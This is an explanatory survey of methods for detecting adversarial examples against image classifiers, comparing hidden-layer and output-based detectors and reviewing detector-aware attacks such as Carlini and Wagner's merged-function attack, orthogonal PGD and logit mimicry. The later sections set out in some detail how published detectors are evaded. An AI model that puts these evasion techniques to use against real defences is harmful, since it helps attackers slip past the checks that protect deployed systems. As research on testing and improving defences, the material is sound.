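Reading every layer avoids having to choose one. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) attaches a separate detector to each intermediate layer and combines their decisions. The combined detector's average accuracy over four attacks was 92.7% on one dataset and 90.5% on another. The paper argues that adversarial noise takes a different form at each layer, so each detector can learn something that the others miss.

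*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) found that using more layers can also make detection worse. The paper tested six standard methods for finding unusual data, including Mahalanobis distance, kernel density and one-class support vector machines, on 16 attacks against an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. It fitted each method to clean images in three representations, two of which were the last hidden layer alone and all the hidden layers joined into one long vector.

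The third was the knowledge matrix, which describes how the network computes its answer for one input. Near an input x, a ReLU network's logits are a linear function, Jx + c. The knowledge matrix is J with each column multiplied by the matching input value and c added as a final column. Each row lists what every pixel value contributes to one class's logit, and the whole row sums to that logit. For a 32 × 32 colour image and ten classes, the matrix has 30,730 entries. Leblanc, Rasolomanana and Armenta had earlier proposed it as the input to an adversarial detector.

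The last hidden layer gave the best results with five of the six methods. The sixth, the one-class support vector machine, was close to guessing on both the last hidden layer (AUROC 0.51) and the knowledge matrix (0.55). With the best of the six methods for each attack, the last hidden layer had an average AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.798 for the knowledge matrix, and scored higher on all 16 attacks. Armenta therefore withdrew the earlier claim about detection.

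Joining all the layers probably fails because the early layers have far more units than the last one, so they dominate any distance computed on the whole vector. Lee and colleagues' detector avoids this problem by reducing each layer to a single score before combining the scores, and its fitted weights can remove layers that do not help. Armenta included this detector as an outside comparison, and it had an average AUROC of 0.937, higher than either the last hidden layer or the knowledge matrix.

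That lead is not clear evidence for reading more layers, because Lee and colleagues' method also uses attack examples to set its weights, whereas the six standard methods used only clean data. Armenta also reduced the last hidden layer's activations to their 16 main directions and applied plain Mahalanobis distance to them, which reached 0.925. On this network, the earlier layers and the training on attacks together added only about 0.01. The knowledge matrix also did best with 16 directions, at 0.817, and fell to 0.590 as Armenta restored more of them, so extra detail can hurt a detector that has no way to pick out the useful parts.

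### What these detectors cost

A detector that reads the hidden layers needs access to their activations, which customers of an online prediction service usually lack. A defender who runs the model must change the software to return the chosen layers' activations, and must keep them in memory until the detector has used them.

These detectors differ widely in how much data they store. For a last hidden layer of 512 units, kernel density requires the activations of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or about 100 MB at four bytes per number. Mahalanobis distance requires only ten means and one covariance matrix, about 1 MB. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 2,048 units, kernel density requires roughly 10 GB and Mahalanobis distance roughly 25 MB.

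Early layers are harder to handle because they can have so many units. One of the networks that Ma, Liu and colleagues tested has a layer of 802,816 units, whose full covariance matrix would have more than 600 billion entries. To reduce the size, Lee and colleagues average each channel over the image, and NIC uses class predictions instead of raw activations when it compares layers. But averaging can dilute a strong disturbance confined to a small part of the image.

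The detectors also add computing time. LID computes distances at every layer, and NIC runs two sets of one-class models. Lee and colleagues' pixel adjustment differs for each layer, so the defender has to compute a gradient and run the network again for every layer in the sum.

Replacing the classifier may create the most work for the defender. Training the same architecture again from a new random start gives different hidden units. As Armenta points out, even two networks that compute the same function can have different activations, because reordering the units, or scaling one up and its outgoing weights down, leaves the outputs unchanged. The stored means, neighbours and detector weights are then meaningless for the new network. The defender has to compute them again and, for detectors trained on attacks, build new adversarial examples against the new model. An output-based detector may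 need a new threshold, but each logit still represents the same class.

### Moving a detector to a new model

GraphRectify is an attempt to keep part of a hidden-layer detector when the classifier changes. It takes activations from four stages of the network, averages each channel over the image, and uses a small learned layer to convert each stage's averages into a vector of 128 numbers. It treats the four vectors as the nodes of a graph, with stronger links between vectors that point in similar directions. Two rounds of computation mix information between linked nodes, and a final small network outputs the probability of an attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train the whole detector on clean images and PGD examples built against the old classifier.

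When a new classifier arrives, they keep the graph part fixed and train only the pieces that connect it to the new network. For stage i, let vᵢ be the new network's vector and uᵢ the vector that the old network produces for the same image. The detector uses a corrected vector

ṽᵢ = vᵢ + 0.1 · tanh(Rᵢ(vᵢ, uᵢ))

where Rᵢ is a small trained network. The tanh keeps each part of the correction between −0.1 and 0.1, so it can adjust the new vector but not replace it. Because the correction depends on uᵢ, the defender has to keep the old classifier and run it on every input.

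They tested three changes of network on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. They varied how much of the training data was available for the new network and used four detector-aware attacks. These are the average AUROCs:

| Detector for the new network | Overall | ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector, not adapted | 0.299 | 0.141 |
| New detector, trained from scratch | 0.840 | 0.781 |
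| GraphRectify without the correction | 0.819 | 0.717 |
| GraphRectify without the old network's vectors | 0.819 | 0.720 |
| GraphRectify | 0.877 | 0.850 |

The first row confirms that a defender cannot reuse a hidden-layer detector without adapting it. The unadapted detector did worse than guessing, so it tended to rank clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. The full method beat training from scratch by 0.037 overall, and by more when the new network had a different type of architecture. Most of the gain came from SVHN (0.938 against 0.819), while the difference on CIFAR-10 was small (0.915 against 0.897). With only 1% of the training data, where reusing an old detector should help most, training from scratch did better on average (0.789 against 0.764).

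The gain probably does not come from the knowledge stored in the old detector. When GraphRectify was given the transferred graph without the old network's vectors, it did slightly worse than a detector trained from scratch. Its advantage therefore depends on running a second classifier alongside the new one, which gives the detector a second representation of each image. A fairer comparison would be with a new detector trained from scratch on the activations of both networks.

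Two other details may favour the full method. On CIFAR-10, the detectors trained from scratch saw only 12,800 clean images at most, out of 42,000 available, in five rounds of up to 20 batches of 128. The published procedure also blocks gradients through the old network's vectors, even when the detector is in use. If the attacks ran on that version, they could not account for how the old network would respond to their changes, and GraphRectify would look harder to evade than it is.

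## How the two kinds compare when the attacker ignores the detector

Most published detection rates for output-based and hidden-layer detectors were measured on different networks, against different attacks and at different false positive rates, so they do not show which kind works better. A few studies have tested both kinds on the same adversarial examples. In the results below, the attacker targets only the classifier, which is the easiest case for any detector.

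### One squeezer, compared at different layers

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Defenses Using Internal Layers* (Jonas and Evans, 2018) makes the most controlled comparison. It keeps the feature squeezing procedure but compares the original image with its squeezed copy at every layer instead of only at the softmax.

They reasoned that an adversarial image is close to its original in pixels but far from it at the output, so the two must move apart somewhere inside the network. They measured this on a CIFAR-10 network with cosine distance, which is 0 when two activation vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The distance grew from layer to layer, and it was larger for adversarial changes than for random ones. A deployed detector does not have the original image, so they used the squeezed copy x̃ in its place:

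s(x) = (1/n) Σ_ℓ d(g_ℓ(x), g_ℓ(x̃))

Here g_ℓ(x) is the vector of activations at layer ℓ, d is the cosine distance and n is the number of layers.

This score can catch an adversarial image even when squeezing doesn't change the classifier's wrong answer. Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 for the adversarial image and 0.93 for the smoothed copy. The L1 distance between the predictions is about 0.04, which looks normal. But if the cosine distances at three hidden layers are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15, their average is 0.20. If the average for clean images is usually near 0.04, a detector would flag this image.

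Jonas and Evans ran FGSM on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and kept the false positive rate below 5%. With the best squeezer, 2 × 2 median smoothing, the softmax comparison caught 12% of the adversarial examples and the comparison across all layers caught 98%.

A gain this large is unlikely to hold for attacks in general. Jonas and Evans used ε = 0.1, which shifts every pixel value by about 25/255, about three times the common limit of 8/255. A change of that size is visible as grain, and smoothing removes some of it, so the early layers would respond differently to the original and smoothed images even if the grain were harmless. Jonas and Evans give no detection rate for images with random noise of the same size, so their detector may partly be detecting noise. FGSM, the only attack they tried, was also the one that squeezing handled worst in Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. They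 left attackers who know about the detector for later work.

### Eight detectors on the same attacks

Aldahdooh and colleagues covered far more attacks. They tested eight detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. These are the averages on CIFAR-10 for three of the detectors, against attacks built with full access to the classifier:

| Detector | Mainly reads | Average detection rate | False positive rate |
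|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Outputs | 44% | 5% |
| LID | Hidden layers | 67% | 10% |
| NIC | Hidden layers | 79% | 10% |

Xu and colleagues reported 84.5% for feature squeezing on the same dataset. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of attacks. The benchmark's website, *detectors review*, lists 17 such attack settings for CIFAR-10, and 13 of them use FGSM, BIM or PGD. Xu and colleagues relied more on CW, which squeezing detects far better. Either average could have been much higher or lower with a different mix of attacks.

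The results for individual attacks are more informative, because the ranking reverses:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Feature squeezing | LID |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ limit of 8/255 | 8% | 94% |
| PGD, L2 limit of 0.25 | 74% | 31% |

Both rows use the same attack algorithm with a different norm and limit. Squeezing detected the L∞ examples at a rate only slightly above its false positive rate. On the L2 version, squeezing caught more than twice as many examples as LID, even though LID had twice the false positive rate.

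### Confidence and the size of the change

The two attacks differ in how far they can move an image. An L∞ limit of 8/255 permits an L2 change of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, about seven times the limit of 0.25 in the second row. PGD keeps raising the classifier's loss after the image crosses the decision boundary, until it runs out of steps, so it uses any room left within the limit to make the wrong answer more confident.

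The classifier's accuracy under each attack is consistent with this. According to *detectors review*, the L∞ attack cut accuracy from 89.1% to 0.8%, while the L2 attack left it at 14.0%. The L2 attack's smaller limit was therefore too tight to fool the classifier on about one in six of the images it had originally classified correctly. On many of the others, the attack probably pushed the image only just across the boundary.

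In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) ran PGD against 14 CIFAR-10 networks, with three L∞ limits on the size of the change, and computed several scores on the same images.

Their consistency score compares the prediction on an image with the predictions on six mildly altered copies. The alterations are a 2° rotation, more brightness, more contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. The score is the average of two numbers, the share of copies that keep the predicted label and 1 minus the mean change in confidence. Embedding drift uses the same six copies but measures how far the activations in the last hidden layer move. The table gives AUROCs for separating clean images from attacked ones:

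| Score | Reads | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Outputs | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Consistency, all six changes | Outputs | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Consistency, noise only | Outputs | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Last hidden layer | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Embedding drift | Last hidden layer | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

As the limit on the size of the change grew, the consistency score got worse and Mahalanobis distance got better, and the two tied at 4/255. The benchmark showed the same reversal, but here only the size of the change varied. Training on attacks cannot explain the reversal either, because Mahalanobis distance on a single layer has no layer weights to fit.

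The first row shows that larger changes made the networks more confident in their wrong answers. Kalita and Singh prove an inequality that explains why this protects an attack from output comparisons. Suppose that the predicted class a leads the next class by a margin of γ logits, and that blurring the image changes the logits by a vector Δ. Another class b can overtake a only if it gains at least γ on it, so a change of label requires

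γ ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

The second step is an equality when b rises by as much as a falls and no other logit changes. For example, if blurring changes the logits by a vector of length 3, it can change the label only when the margin is at most 4.24, so it cannot change the label of an adversarial input with a margin of 5. A change in confidence can still trigger the detector when the label stays the same, but a large margin makes such changes small too.

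A hidden-layer score can detect an attack even if the label doesn't change. Larger perturbations also tend to push the activations further from those of clean images, which makes the attack easier to detect with Mahalanobis distance and LID. Small perturbations move the activations less, which leaves little difference for LID to detect.

Embedding drift is the exception, since it worked well at every size. Comparing it with the consistency score also repeats Jonas and Evans's comparison under more realistic conditions, because both measures come from the same six copies. Reading the last hidden layer instead of the outputs raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91 at the smallest limit and from 0.73 to 0.89 at the largest. This gain is much smaller than the jump from 12% to 98%, but it is better evidence that the hidden layers add something useful, because it comes from a stronger attack, smaller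 changes and 14 networks.

The advantage was specific to attacks. When Kalita and Singh gave the same networks photographs of house numbers, embedding drift had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.89 for the maximum softmax probability. Confidence also beat the consistency score at finding ordinary mistakes on clean images, by 0.920 to 0.904.

### Output scores that do not need the label to change

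Output-based tests other than squeezing and consistency scores can detect confident attacks. Roth and colleagues' noise test uses only logits, and it caught nearly all PGD examples with an L∞ limit of 8/255. But Kalita and Singh's noise-only score had an AUROC of 0.06 on attacks of the same size, which means it almost always ranked attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

The networks and noise levels differed, but the two scores also use different information. Suppose noise reduces the wrong class's lead from 10 logits to 8. With two classes, the confidence falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9997, so a score based on confidence barely changes, while a test on the logits measures the full shift of 2. The weakness on confident attacks therefore comes from using scores that depend on a change in the prediction, not from using the outputs.

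### Training on the tested attack

In the benchmark, LID had another advantage over squeezing. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained it separately for each attack, using 70% of the data for training and the rest for testing. LID therefore scored 94% after training on PGD examples with the same norm and limit as the test examples. Aldahdooh and colleagues also trained the detector that combines kernel density and dropout uncertainty this way. They used no attacks to train feature squeezing or NIC.

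But LID was also trained on the L2 attack it was tested on, and still caught only 31%. Training on the attack used in the test may have raised all of LID's results, but it does not explain the difference between the two rows. Confidence and the size of the change explain that difference better.

The accuracy that a trained detector loses on an unfamiliar attack varies widely. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a detector that uses neither the classifier's outputs nor its hidden layers. It computes 51 statistics of the image itself, such as how much of its detail is at high frequencies, and passes them to a small classifier. Accuracy ranged from 97.8% to 99.75% on attacks that the small classifier had trained on, and from 86.2% to 99.6% on others. The highest error rate therefore rose from 2.2% to 13.8%, and even half that rate would be a serious problem for a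 detector whose inputs are mostly clean.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) also criticises detectors that depend on attack examples, because this limits how well they detect new attacks. It notes that some newer methods avoid the problem but need a lot of computing resources. One of them, BEYOND, uses a separate large network to check whether an image's features stay stable under small alterations. In the paper's comparison, this network added almost 12 times as many parameters as the classifier had.

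### Transferred attacks

The benchmark's most striking reversal came when the attacker built the examples on a different network:

| PGD on CIFAR-10, L∞ limit of 8/255 | Feature squeezing | LID |
|---|---|---|
| Built on the classifier itself | 8% | 94% |
| Transferred from another network | 46% | 3% |

Confidence probably explains squeezing's improvement too. An attacker who optimises against a substitute controls the substitute's confidence but not the real classifier's. The real classifier will often favour the wrong answer by a smaller margin, so squeezing can change its answer more easily.

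LID flagged only 3% of transferred examples, while its false positive rate on clean images was 10%. Flagging 10% of inputs at random would have caught about three times as many.

Whether this is a failure of the hidden layers depends on how Aldahdooh and colleagues trained the detector for this test. They most likely reused the detectors trained on direct attacks, because they list the same false positive rates for transferred and direct attacks. Retraining LID on transferred examples would also have changed how it scored clean images, which would almost certainly have changed those rates.

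The 3% then shows that what LID learned from direct attacks does not carry over to transferred ones, though transferred examples may still leave traces in the hidden layers. A detector can easily learn a rule that points the wrong way on a new attack, as happened with dropout uncertainty after training on FGSM. Lu and colleagues got similarly poor results for LID on transferred examples.

Aldahdooh and colleagues did not run NIC, a hidden-layer detector trained without attack examples, on transferred examples. Their benchmark therefore does not show how well such a detector would do against them. This gap is important for online services that keep their models secret, since transferred attacks are one of the main threats they face.

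### Unequal false positive rates

The benchmark's averages are also hard to compare because the detectors raise different numbers of false alarms. Suppose again that 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial. Out of 100,000 inputs, the CIFAR-10 averages would give these results:

| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 100 | False alarms | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 44 | 4,995 | 114 |
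| LID | 67 | 9,990 | 149 |
| NIC | 79 | 9,990 | 126 |

NIC catches the most attacks, but squeezing raises slightly fewer false alarms for each attack it catches. A fair comparison would set all three detectors to the same false positive rate, but the published averages allow only a rough bound on NIC's lead over squeezing. A defender could bring squeezing up to a 10% false positive rate by flagging 5.3% of the accepted inputs at random, which would raise its average detection rate to 47%. Lowering the threshold should catch more attacks than random flagging, so NIC's real lead is probably less than 32 percentage points.

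Some papers use even looser settings. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) includes feature squeezing as a baseline, with median smoothing as the only squeezer and a threshold set for a 20% false positive rate on the training data. Its detection rates for that baseline are not comparable with Xu and colleagues' results at a 5% false positive rate, although both would be listed as "feature squeezing" in a later survey.

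The nominal false positive rate can also be wrong. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a hidden-layer detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class, which seemed to resist attacks that defeated similar detectors. Its threshold was set on the same images used to fit the covariance matrices. On new clean images, its false positive rate was 77%, so it caught attacks mainly because it flagged most inputs. Images used to fit a covariance matrix look more typical under that matrix than new images do, especially when each class has few images. Defenders can avoid this problem by setting the threshold on images not used for fitting.

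### A perfect score on Tiny-ImageNet

NIC had a detection rate of 100% on every attack that Aldahdooh and colleagues ran against their Tiny-ImageNet classifier, at a false positive rate of 10%. This result is somewhat suspect because Tiny-ImageNet is harder than CIFAR-10, where NIC averaged 79%, and the classifier was right on only 64% of clean images. In its inventors' own tests, NIC also raised far more false alarms than usual on ImageNet.

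The attacks also varied widely in strength. *detectors review* lists one version of PGD, which limits the sum of all the pixel changes, that reduced the classifier's accuracy only to 45%. It would be remarkable if a detector caught every successful example of such a weak attack, and of all the others, when Aldahdooh and colleagues had not tuned its one-class support vector machines.

Poor tuning alone doesn't obviously explain the 100%, because a boundary drawn too tightly around the training images would also reject new clean images, pushing the false positive rate far above 10%. The detector may also have responded to some difference in how the clean and attacked images were prepared, such as rounding, but there is no direct evidence of this. Two simple tests would help. The detector should accept clean images passed unchanged through the attack software, and it should accept most images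 with random noise of the same size as the attack. Until someone runs these tests, the 100% is weak evidence for NIC.

### Disagreement within the hidden-layer family

Two hidden-layer detectors can differ from each other as much as hidden-layer detectors differ from output-based ones. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* tested an attack that makes much larger changes than usual, with an L2 distance of about 12 on CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis distance flagged every example when the attacker ignored it, while a detector based on cosine similarity to the nearest clean images flagged none.

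One possible reason is that cosine similarity ignores the length of an activation vector. If an attack makes the activations unusually large but leaves their direction much the same, Mahalanobis distance will rise while cosine similarity barely changes. Whatever the reason, a defender who had tested only one of the two measures would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what can be detected from hidden layers.

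Which detector does better can also depend on the attack's goal. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared four attacks on models that answer questions about images. Its new attack is designed to preserve the image's meaning in the features that the model extracts. Mahalanobis distance on such features detected this attack less readily than it detected the other three. Feature squeezing detected it about as well as it detected one of the other attacks, which Mahalanobis distance caught more easily. But this version of squeezing measured whether the answers became more or less correct, so a defender could not use it on real traffic, where the right answers are unknown.

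### Functional attribution

The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, April 2026) aims to find inputs that a network handles through abnormal internal processes. Keenan and colleagues tested it mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. The detector does not read activations, although it sounds like a hidden-layer method, so the usual labels can be misleading.

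Instead, the defender makes many slightly different versions of the network by moving its weights in small random steps around their trained values. For each version wₜ, the detector records the loss on the label ŷ that the original network predicted:

ℓₜ(x) = −log p_ŷ(x; wₜ)

This gives a series of losses for each image. The detector then measures how closely a new image's series correlates with those of trusted clean images, and treats a low correlation as suspicious. If the network identifies clean pictures of aeroplanes by their wings, a change in weights that damages its ability to recognise wings will raise the loss on all of them together. An image that the network calls an aeroplane for some other reason will respond differently.

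Functional attribution is output-based because its score depends only on class probabilities from several versions of the network, although the defender needs the weights to produce those versions, as with dropout. It measures how the outputs respond to changes in the weights, whereas feature squeezing measures how they respond to changes in the input. A wrong answer can be very confident and stable under blurring, and still respond unusually to changes in the weights.

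On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Keenan and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0.982 |
| AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks | 0.972 |
| Square, which uses only the model's answers and no gradients | 0.888 |
| FGSM | 0.880 |

The stronger gradient attacks were easier to detect than FGSM, and PGD was the easiest, even though it thoroughly defeats confidence thresholds. However, these results come from a version of the method that needs all the test images at once. It places the images on a map according to how well their losses correlate, then scores each one by its average distance to the ten nearest trusted images. Keenan and colleagues think this version does better partly because abnormal inputs resemble one another and form clusters. A single adversarial image among thousands of clean ones would not form a cluster, so the AUROC could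 be lower in ordinary use.

They also ran no other detector on these adversarial examples, so the 0.98 on PGD cannot be compared directly with the 0.89 to 0.94 that Kalita and Singh found for embedding drift. The method is also slow, taking about 120 milliseconds per image on a high-end graphics processor with 2,000 versions of the network. On backdoors, about 250 versions worked nearly as well and cut the time to around 15 milliseconds, but Keenan and colleagues did not report whether so few versions would be enough for adversarial examples.

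## Attackers who know the detector

Most published detectors, whether they use the classifier's outputs or its hidden layers, catch very few adversarial inputs when the attacker knows about the detector. But detector-aware attacks are harder to run well than they look, and several detectors have seemed robust only because the attack used to test them got stuck before finding inputs that evade detection.

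### Adding the detector's score to the attack

An ordinary attack minimises a loss L(x′) that is low when the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. To evade a detector with score s as well, attackers usually minimise

L(x′) + λ · s(x′)

within the same limit ε on the change. The constant λ sets how much the detector counts. If it is too small, the image fools the classifier but the detector rejects it. If it is too large, the image looks clean and the classifier still gets it right.

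Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this "perturbation waste", because the attack uses some of its limited perturbation on a condition it has already met. There may be no single good λ, because the value that suits the start of the search may not suit the end. The two gradients also often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step towards one goal undoes progress on the other.

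They propose following one gradient at a time. The attack lowers L while the classifier is still right and lowers s once the classifier is wrong. A second version also removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. Suppose the best direction for fooling the classifier is (1, 0) and the best direction for evading the detector is (−0.8, 0.6). A step of length 1 along (1, 0) moves the image 0.8 units in the wrong direction for evading the detector. Removing that part leaves (0.36, 0.48), which still helps fool the classifier and, if the step is small, doesn't change the detector's score.

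Bryniarski and colleagues tried both versions on four detectors that nobody had defeated. An attack succeeds if the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen class and the detector accepts the image. The table gives the better version's result for each detector at L∞ limits of 0.01 (about 2.5/255) and 0.031 (about 8/255).

| Detector | Reads | Success in the original tests | New attack, 0.01, 5% false positives | New attack, 0.031, 50% false positives |
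|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Hidden layers | 2% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Hidden layers | at most 13% | 83% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Outputs of two networks | at most 9% | 93% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | Pixel statistics | 3% | 99% | 62% |

At the larger limit and a 5% false positive rate, the attack succeeded every time against all four detectors. Even a detector that rejected half of all clean images let most of the attacks through (last column). The steganalysis result is the weakest evidence of the four, because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced that detector's original decision rule with a small neural network. Neither version of the attack was always better. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller limit, the simpler version succeeded 83% of the time and the other 37%.

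### Signs that an attack got stuck

A detector-aware attack can fail because no image within the allowed change would work, or because the search missed the images that would. Both produce the same low success rate. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list several signs of a failed search. A one-step attack may do better than one with many steps, random search may find adversarial examples where gradients find none, or allowing larger changes may not raise the success rate. The clearest sign is an attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time with no limit on the change, since without a limit the attacker could replace the image with one from another class.

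By that last test, the attack in Xu and colleagues' reply on feature squeezing was stuck, because it succeeded on at most 68% of digits even with no limit on distortion.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned signs like these into automatic checks and used them to repair earlier evaluations. The original attack on Deep Neural Rejection, a detector that treats attacks as an extra class, had stopped before it converged and sometimes got trapped in the rejection class. Adding steps and using a loss that avoided that class cut the share of images that withstood the attack from 75% to 3%. In another detector, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, the gradients for one of the tests were so small that the attack barely moved. Rescaling them and doubling the number of steps to 100 cut the share from 77% to 1%.

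Ready-made attacks can also make a detector look more robust than it is. On that second detector, a standard automatic attack failed on 3% of images with one loss function and 68% with another. Pintor and colleagues also ran both versions on a network from Stutz and colleagues, apparently the confidence-calibrated one, and accuracy stayed at 90%, about the same as on clean images. Stutz and colleagues' own attacks had found confident wrong answers for 68% of images with a similar limit on the change to each image. The checks did flag a problem in this case, because attacks with no limit on the change also failed. But Pintor and colleagues warn that a lack of warnings from the checks does not show that a detector is robust, since a better attack may still exist.

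### Carlini and Wagner's ten detectors

The best-known study of this kind is also one of the earliest. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including three detectors that used hidden layers, and defeated all ten. Six were much less effective than their inventors had believed, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

The middle-layer network that Metzen and colleagues proposed was one of the six. It detected 81% of CW examples, with a false positive rate of 28%. If 1 input in 1,000 were adversarial, it would raise about 345 false alarms for every attack it caught.

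To attack this detector and others like it, Carlini and Wagner merged the detector and the classifier into a single function. Let D be the detector's own logit, which is positive when it judges the input adversarial. They kept the classifier's logits z and added one more class with the score

(1 + D) · maxᵢ zᵢ

If the classifier's top logit is 8 and D is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If D is −0.3, the extra class scores 5.6 and the classifier's top class wins. An image that the merged function assigns to the attacker's chosen class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector, and the ordinary CW attack can search for it directly. Against the middle-layer network, the attack raised the average L2 change from 0.169 to 0.227, which was still invisible. In a test on MNIST, examples built on one trained detector also worked against another 84% of the time, or 98% of the time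 if they were high-confidence examples.

Kernel density did worse on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than their originals and so looked less suspicious. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite for most CW examples on the same dataset. The results most likely differ because the two teams used different networks, but a defender can hardly rely on a score that tends to rise under attack on one network and fall on another.

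On MNIST the detector worked against attackers who were unaware of it, so Carlini and Wagner had to target it. They first built an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it using a penalty that fell to zero once the example's density was above the median for training images. The average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to start noticing. The attacker could estimate the density well enough from a separate 5% of the training images, without the defender's data.

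Dropout disagreement, which uses only the network's predictions, was the hardest of the ten detectors to defeat. It caught 75% of CW examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack did not account for the detector. Attacking the merged function failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the examples.

Carlini and Wagner traced this failure to the loss. The dropout score comes from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude during a search, while the classifier's logits vary far less, so no single constant could keep the two parts of the loss in balance. They therefore removed the detector's score from the loss. They fixed several random choices of which units to switch off, computed the ordinary CW loss for each resulting network, and minimised the average. An image that fools all of those networks will usually fool others with different units missing, so the networks'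 predictions agree and the detector's score stays low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

It did need much larger changes. The table shows how much each detector multiplied the average L2 change that a successful attack required:

| Detector | Reads | Data | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout disagreement | Outputs | CIFAR-10 | about 5 |
| Dropout disagreement | Outputs | MNIST | 1.8 |
| Kernel density | Last hidden layer | MNIST | 1.9 |
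| Middle-layer network | Hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | Pixels | MNIST | 1.1 |
| Prediction after a 3 × 3 blur | Outputs | MNIST | 1.0 |

The factor of five is the best result in the study, though the attacker's changes to CIFAR-10 images were still imperceptible. It comes more from dropout's randomness than from using the outputs, because the blur detector also uses the outputs and gave no protection. A blur is one more convolutional layer, so the attacker can compute gradients through it. Dropout forces the attacker to fool many networks at once, which is about as hard as fooling a network they cannot inspect.

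One of the other detectors shows that a real statistical difference can be useless for detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial digits differ from clean ones in their least important principal components, the directions in which the training images vary least. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this and traced it to the border pixels of MNIST images, which are almost always exactly 0 and which ordinary attacks change slightly. An attacker can avoid creating the difference by leaving those pixels unchanged, and the difference doesn't exist on CIFAR-10.

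### Why standard attacks are easier to catch

After 2017, researchers increasingly tested their own defences against informed attackers, but these tests often missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them, although nearly all had passed such a test.

Roth and colleagues' noise test was among them, and Tramèr and colleagues used it to explain why standard attacks are so easy to detect. The gain that the test looks for in another class equals the predicted class's lead without noise minus its average lead with noise. Here is how it might work out for four images:

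| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Gain by the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| CW, low confidence | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |
| Attack that imitates a clean image | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Noise shrinks the abnormally large lead that PGD gives the wrong class, and it pushes a low-confidence CW image back across the nearby decision boundary. The two kinds of image look unusual in opposite ways, but an image can fool a classifier without having an abnormally large lead or sitting that close to the boundary.

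Roth and colleagues had tested an attack that averaged PGD's loss over noise. It failed because this loss still rewarded increasing the wrong class's lead without limit, which made the examples look odd to the test. More steps or better gradients would not have fixed this. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a clean image from another class and minimised the squared distance between its logits and those of the adversarial image. The test caught 17% of these examples, and none once they also averaged this distance over noise. Hosseini and colleagues independently developed a nearly identical attack, logit mimicry.

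The same problem seems to affect hidden-layer detectors, including one based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Ma and colleagues did not propose LID as a defence, but they argued that it was hard to evade because a CW attack with a LID penalty never succeeded. That attack could change the image by any amount, so a 0% success rate is a sign that it was stuck. Athalye and colleagues attributed the failure to LID's use of nearest neighbours. An attacker can use the gradient to change an image's distances to its current neighbours, but those neighbours change as the image moves, so the direction that looked best turns out to be wrong.

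They built high-confidence examples against the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of LID might, instead of trying to repair the attack. They limited each pixel change to 0.015, or about 4/255. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the adversarial examples and 98% of clean images, so it was hardly better than flagging images at random.

Athalye and colleagues got this result with detectors trained on CW and FGSM examples and not retrained on high-confidence ones. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' benchmark, a LID detector trained on strong PGD examples caught 94% of them. So LID may well be able to detect high-confidence attacks when trained on them, but a detector trained on other attacks can miss them completely. Athalye and colleagues' result also doesn't show how a retrained detector would fare against an attacker who targeted it.

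### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size ε could use it to build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. This holds whether the detector uses the classifier's outputs, its hidden layers or anything else. The argument is more general than a list of defeated detectors, which does not prove that the next one will fail.

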